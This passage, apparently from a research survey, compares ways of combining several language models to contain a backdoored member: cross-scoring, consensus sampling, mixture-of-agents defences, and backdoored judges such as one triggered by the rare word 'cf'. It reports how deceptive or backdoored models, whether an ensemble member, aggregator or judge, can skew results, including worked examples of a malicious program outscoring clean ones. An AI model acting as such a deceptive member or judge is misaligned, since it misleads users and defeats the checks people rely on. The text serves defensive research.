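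McDanel reports no experiment. The proposal assumes that the models do not share a hidden weakness and that the malicious part makes up a fairly large share of the program. The second assumption is a serious limitation, because a few lines can create a security hole.

Suppose each ordinary token adds 0.5 to the total before averaging, and each malicious token adds 8. A 500-token program with five malicious tokens would score 0.575, barely worse than the 0.5 of a program with none. In a 20-token program, the same five tokens would raise the score to about 2.4.

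Unusual but correct code also scores badly. A programmer may have good reasons to use a rare library, an inventive algorithm or a company's own naming rules, but other models will assign the resulting code a lower probability. If a harmless program scored 0.6 for such a reason, the system would choose the malicious 500-token program over it. Because the score measures how typical the code is, a common mistake could also score better than a correct solution.

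A compromised model can also distort the scores it gives. In a group of three, the other honest model and the compromised model score each honest program. If their scores are 0.5 and 3, the average is 1.75. Only the two honest models score the malicious program, so it wins with a lower average of 0.575. Log probabilities have no lower limit, so this method has the same weakness as averaging logits.

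Giving each model one vote would limit that influence. *Inhibitory Attacks* tested a version where each of three models votes for whichever of the other two answers it finds more probable. Across six main models, this suppressed an average of 98%, 100% and 78% of replies for the three kinds of fingerprint. The last kind was harder to suppress because its replies looked more like normal text. The method also did worse when all three models had the same kind of fingerprint with different triggers. Answers were at most 50 tokens long, so the results are little evidence of whether the method would suppress a small change hidden in a long program.

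### Answering only when the models agree

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, allow the system to refuse. The developer has $k$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. The system then works as follows:

1. It picks a model at random and has it write an answer $y$.
2. It calculates the probability $p_i(y)$ that each model gives to that answer.
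3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest values divided by the average of all $k$.
4. If it rejects the answer, it starts again. After $R$ rejections, it gives no answer.

For example, a system might combine three models, two of them assumed safe. If the backdoored model gives a malicious answer a probability of 90% and the clean models each give it a probability of one in a million, the system accepts that answer about once in 300,000 times. It always accepts an answer to which all three models give the same probability.

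For any set of unsafe answers $U$, the method guarantees that

$$\Pr[\text{output in } U] \;\le\; R \times (\text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models}),$$

where a model's risk is the probability that it gives an answer in $U$. To get around this, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than $k-s$ models.

The drawback is that even good models may seldom agree on a long text. Kalai and colleagues measure two models' overlap by taking the smaller of their probabilities for each possible answer and adding these up. If the two clean models in a group of three overlap by 20%, the chance of no answer after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$, or 35% for ten rounds. For long free text, the overlap can shrink exponentially with length, so the system may almost always return no answer. The method is better suited to yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers such as chemical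 formulas.

In a small test on 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The system never returned any of these pictures, and with four rounds it always gave an answer. But the two clean sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely, unlike models from different suppliers.

Like cross-scoring, this method discards good answers that only one model would give. Kalai and colleagues accept this because the one brilliant model in a group could also be the malicious one. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a later variant that refuses less often. When every round has failed, it flips a coin to decide whether to refuse or to return one of the best-supported candidates, all of which the original rule would have rejected.

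### A deceptive member in a mixture of agents

In a mixture of agents, language models read one another's answers and a final model, the aggregator, writes a synthesis. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) studied a system with three layers. Three models answer the question, three more read those answers and write new ones, and the aggregator combines the second set.

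The researchers instructed some members to deceive rather than training backdoors into them. The study therefore shows what a compromised member could do once its backdoor is active, but not whether an attacker could plant such a backdoor or trigger it reliably. A backdoored member would also behave normally on most questions, whereas these members tried to deceive every time.

One task was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 open instructions. Its main score is how often a judge model picks the system's answer over GPT-4's, adjusted for answer length. The other task used 500 hard multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The aggregator could not see the passage, so it relied on the other members' arguments. The researchers gave honest members the correct answer and deceptive members a wrong answer to defend. The strongest deceivers, called opposers,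 also argued against the correct answer.

| Task | Aggregator alone | All members honest | One deceptive member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open instructions (win rate) | 38.1% | 49.2% | 37.9% |
| Reading test, members see the full passage (accuracy) | 46.2% | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| Reading test, members see different parts of the passage (accuracy) | 37.9% | 92.8% | 44.3% |

On open instructions, a single deceptive member, Llama-3.1-405B, removed the entire benefit of the other models. It was the largest model in the system, and smaller deceivers did less damage. The much larger loss in the second reading test could have causes other than splitting the passage, because that test also used a different aggregator and its deceiver ignored the other members' answers.

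The deceivers' position also affected accuracy. On the full-passage test, accuracy fell to 23.2% with three opposers in the first layer, compared with 64.2% with all three in the second. False arguments from the first layer reached every model in the second. Deceivers in the second layer read honest answers first, which made their own arguments less misleading. When the researchers withheld those honest answers, deceivers closer to the aggregator did more damage.

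Wolf and colleagues tried four defences against the most damaging attack on the reading test:

| Defence | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | The aggregator reads all three answers | 44% |
| Dropout and vote | The aggregator answers from different subsets of the three, and the most common result wins | 61% |
| Dropout and cluster | Software groups those results by similarity, and the aggregator combines the larger group | 80% |
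| Cluster and filter | Software groups the three answers by similarity and removes the smaller group before the aggregator reads them | 82% |
| Cluster and prompt | The aggregator reads all three answers and is free to use the grouping | 55% |

A count of the subsets suggests why dropout and vote recovered so little. Three answers form seven non-empty subsets, and four of them include the deceiver's answer. If the aggregator follows the deceiver whenever it reads that answer, the deceiver wins the vote four to three.

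Cluster-and-filter needs less computation and did best, but splitting three different answers into two groups always leaves one on its own. This means the method discards an answer even when every model is honest. If two deceptive models gave similar answers, it would probably discard the honest one. On open instructions, both dropout-and-cluster and cluster-and-filter restored the win rate to about 50%.

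### When the judge or aggregator is compromised

All these defences depend on a trustworthy aggregator. A judge model that selects the best answer must be trustworthy too. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoor into a judge that scores answers from 1 to 5 by poisoning 10% of its training data. The trigger was the rare word "cf", which the attacker's own model put in every answer.

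The backdoor raised the judge's average score for the attacker's model from 1.5 to 4.9, although GPT-4o-mini scored the same answers at 1.6. Poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to make the judge award the top score 81% of the time. A second judge, which compared pairs of answers, preferred the attacker's model 95% of the time, up from 22.5% without the backdoor. Averaging the weights of the two backdoored judges removed the effect on scores in this test.

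In an ensemble with such a judge, an attacker who also controlled one member could make it write the trigger in its answer, and that answer would win almost every time, however good the others were. An attacker who compromises the aggregator in a mixture of agents may not need to control a second model, because the aggregator also reads the user's question. A trigger in the question reaches it directly, and it can then ignore the other members' answers.

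*MADBench* found this weakness in debates as well. If the orchestrator, the model that runs the debate, was compromised, it could override the other models because it assigned the tasks, made the final decision and operated the tools. The honest debating models were harder to sway, and at most 3.26% of those that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

A vote among three unrelated models cuts a 1% risk of a backdoor to about 0.03%, as calculated earlier. If one model writes the final answer, the risk stays at 1% or more, however many models are combined.

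Several judges can share the decision, but *RoPoLL* (2026) shows that no way of combining their scores can be reliable in general unless fewer than half of the judges are corrupt. Judges also make many of the same mistakes, as Kohli's panel of nine did. Where the task allows it, a developer can avoid the problem by using ordinary software to count extracted answers, since it has no trained weights that could hide a backdoor.

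### What several models cost

The table estimates the cost of each arrangement relative to one model's answer. The estimates assume a question of 1,000 tokens, answers of 500 tokens, the same prices for all models, and output tokens that cost five times as much as input tokens. For cross-scoring, they also assume that each model has already processed the question and needs to process only the other programs.

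| Arrangement | Three models per layer | Five models per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Software counts extracted answers | 3.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Models score one another's answers | 3.9 times | 7.9 times |
| One more model writes a synthesis | 4.4 times | 6.7 times |
| Mixture of agents with two layers and an aggregator | 8.7 times | 15.3 times |
| The same, with dropout and vote on every subset | 16 times | 56 times |

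Dropout and vote takes a lot of compute because the aggregator has to write an answer for every non-empty subset of the models' answers, and five answers have 31 such subsets. Models in the same layer can run at the same time, so a simple vote takes only as long as its slowest member, while a mixture of agents has to run its layers one after another.

Several small models can still cost less than one large one. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a panel of smaller judge models outperformed a single leading model and cost up to seven times less. If an agent can spend money or change files, a developer could also use the extra models only for those actions and one model for everything else.
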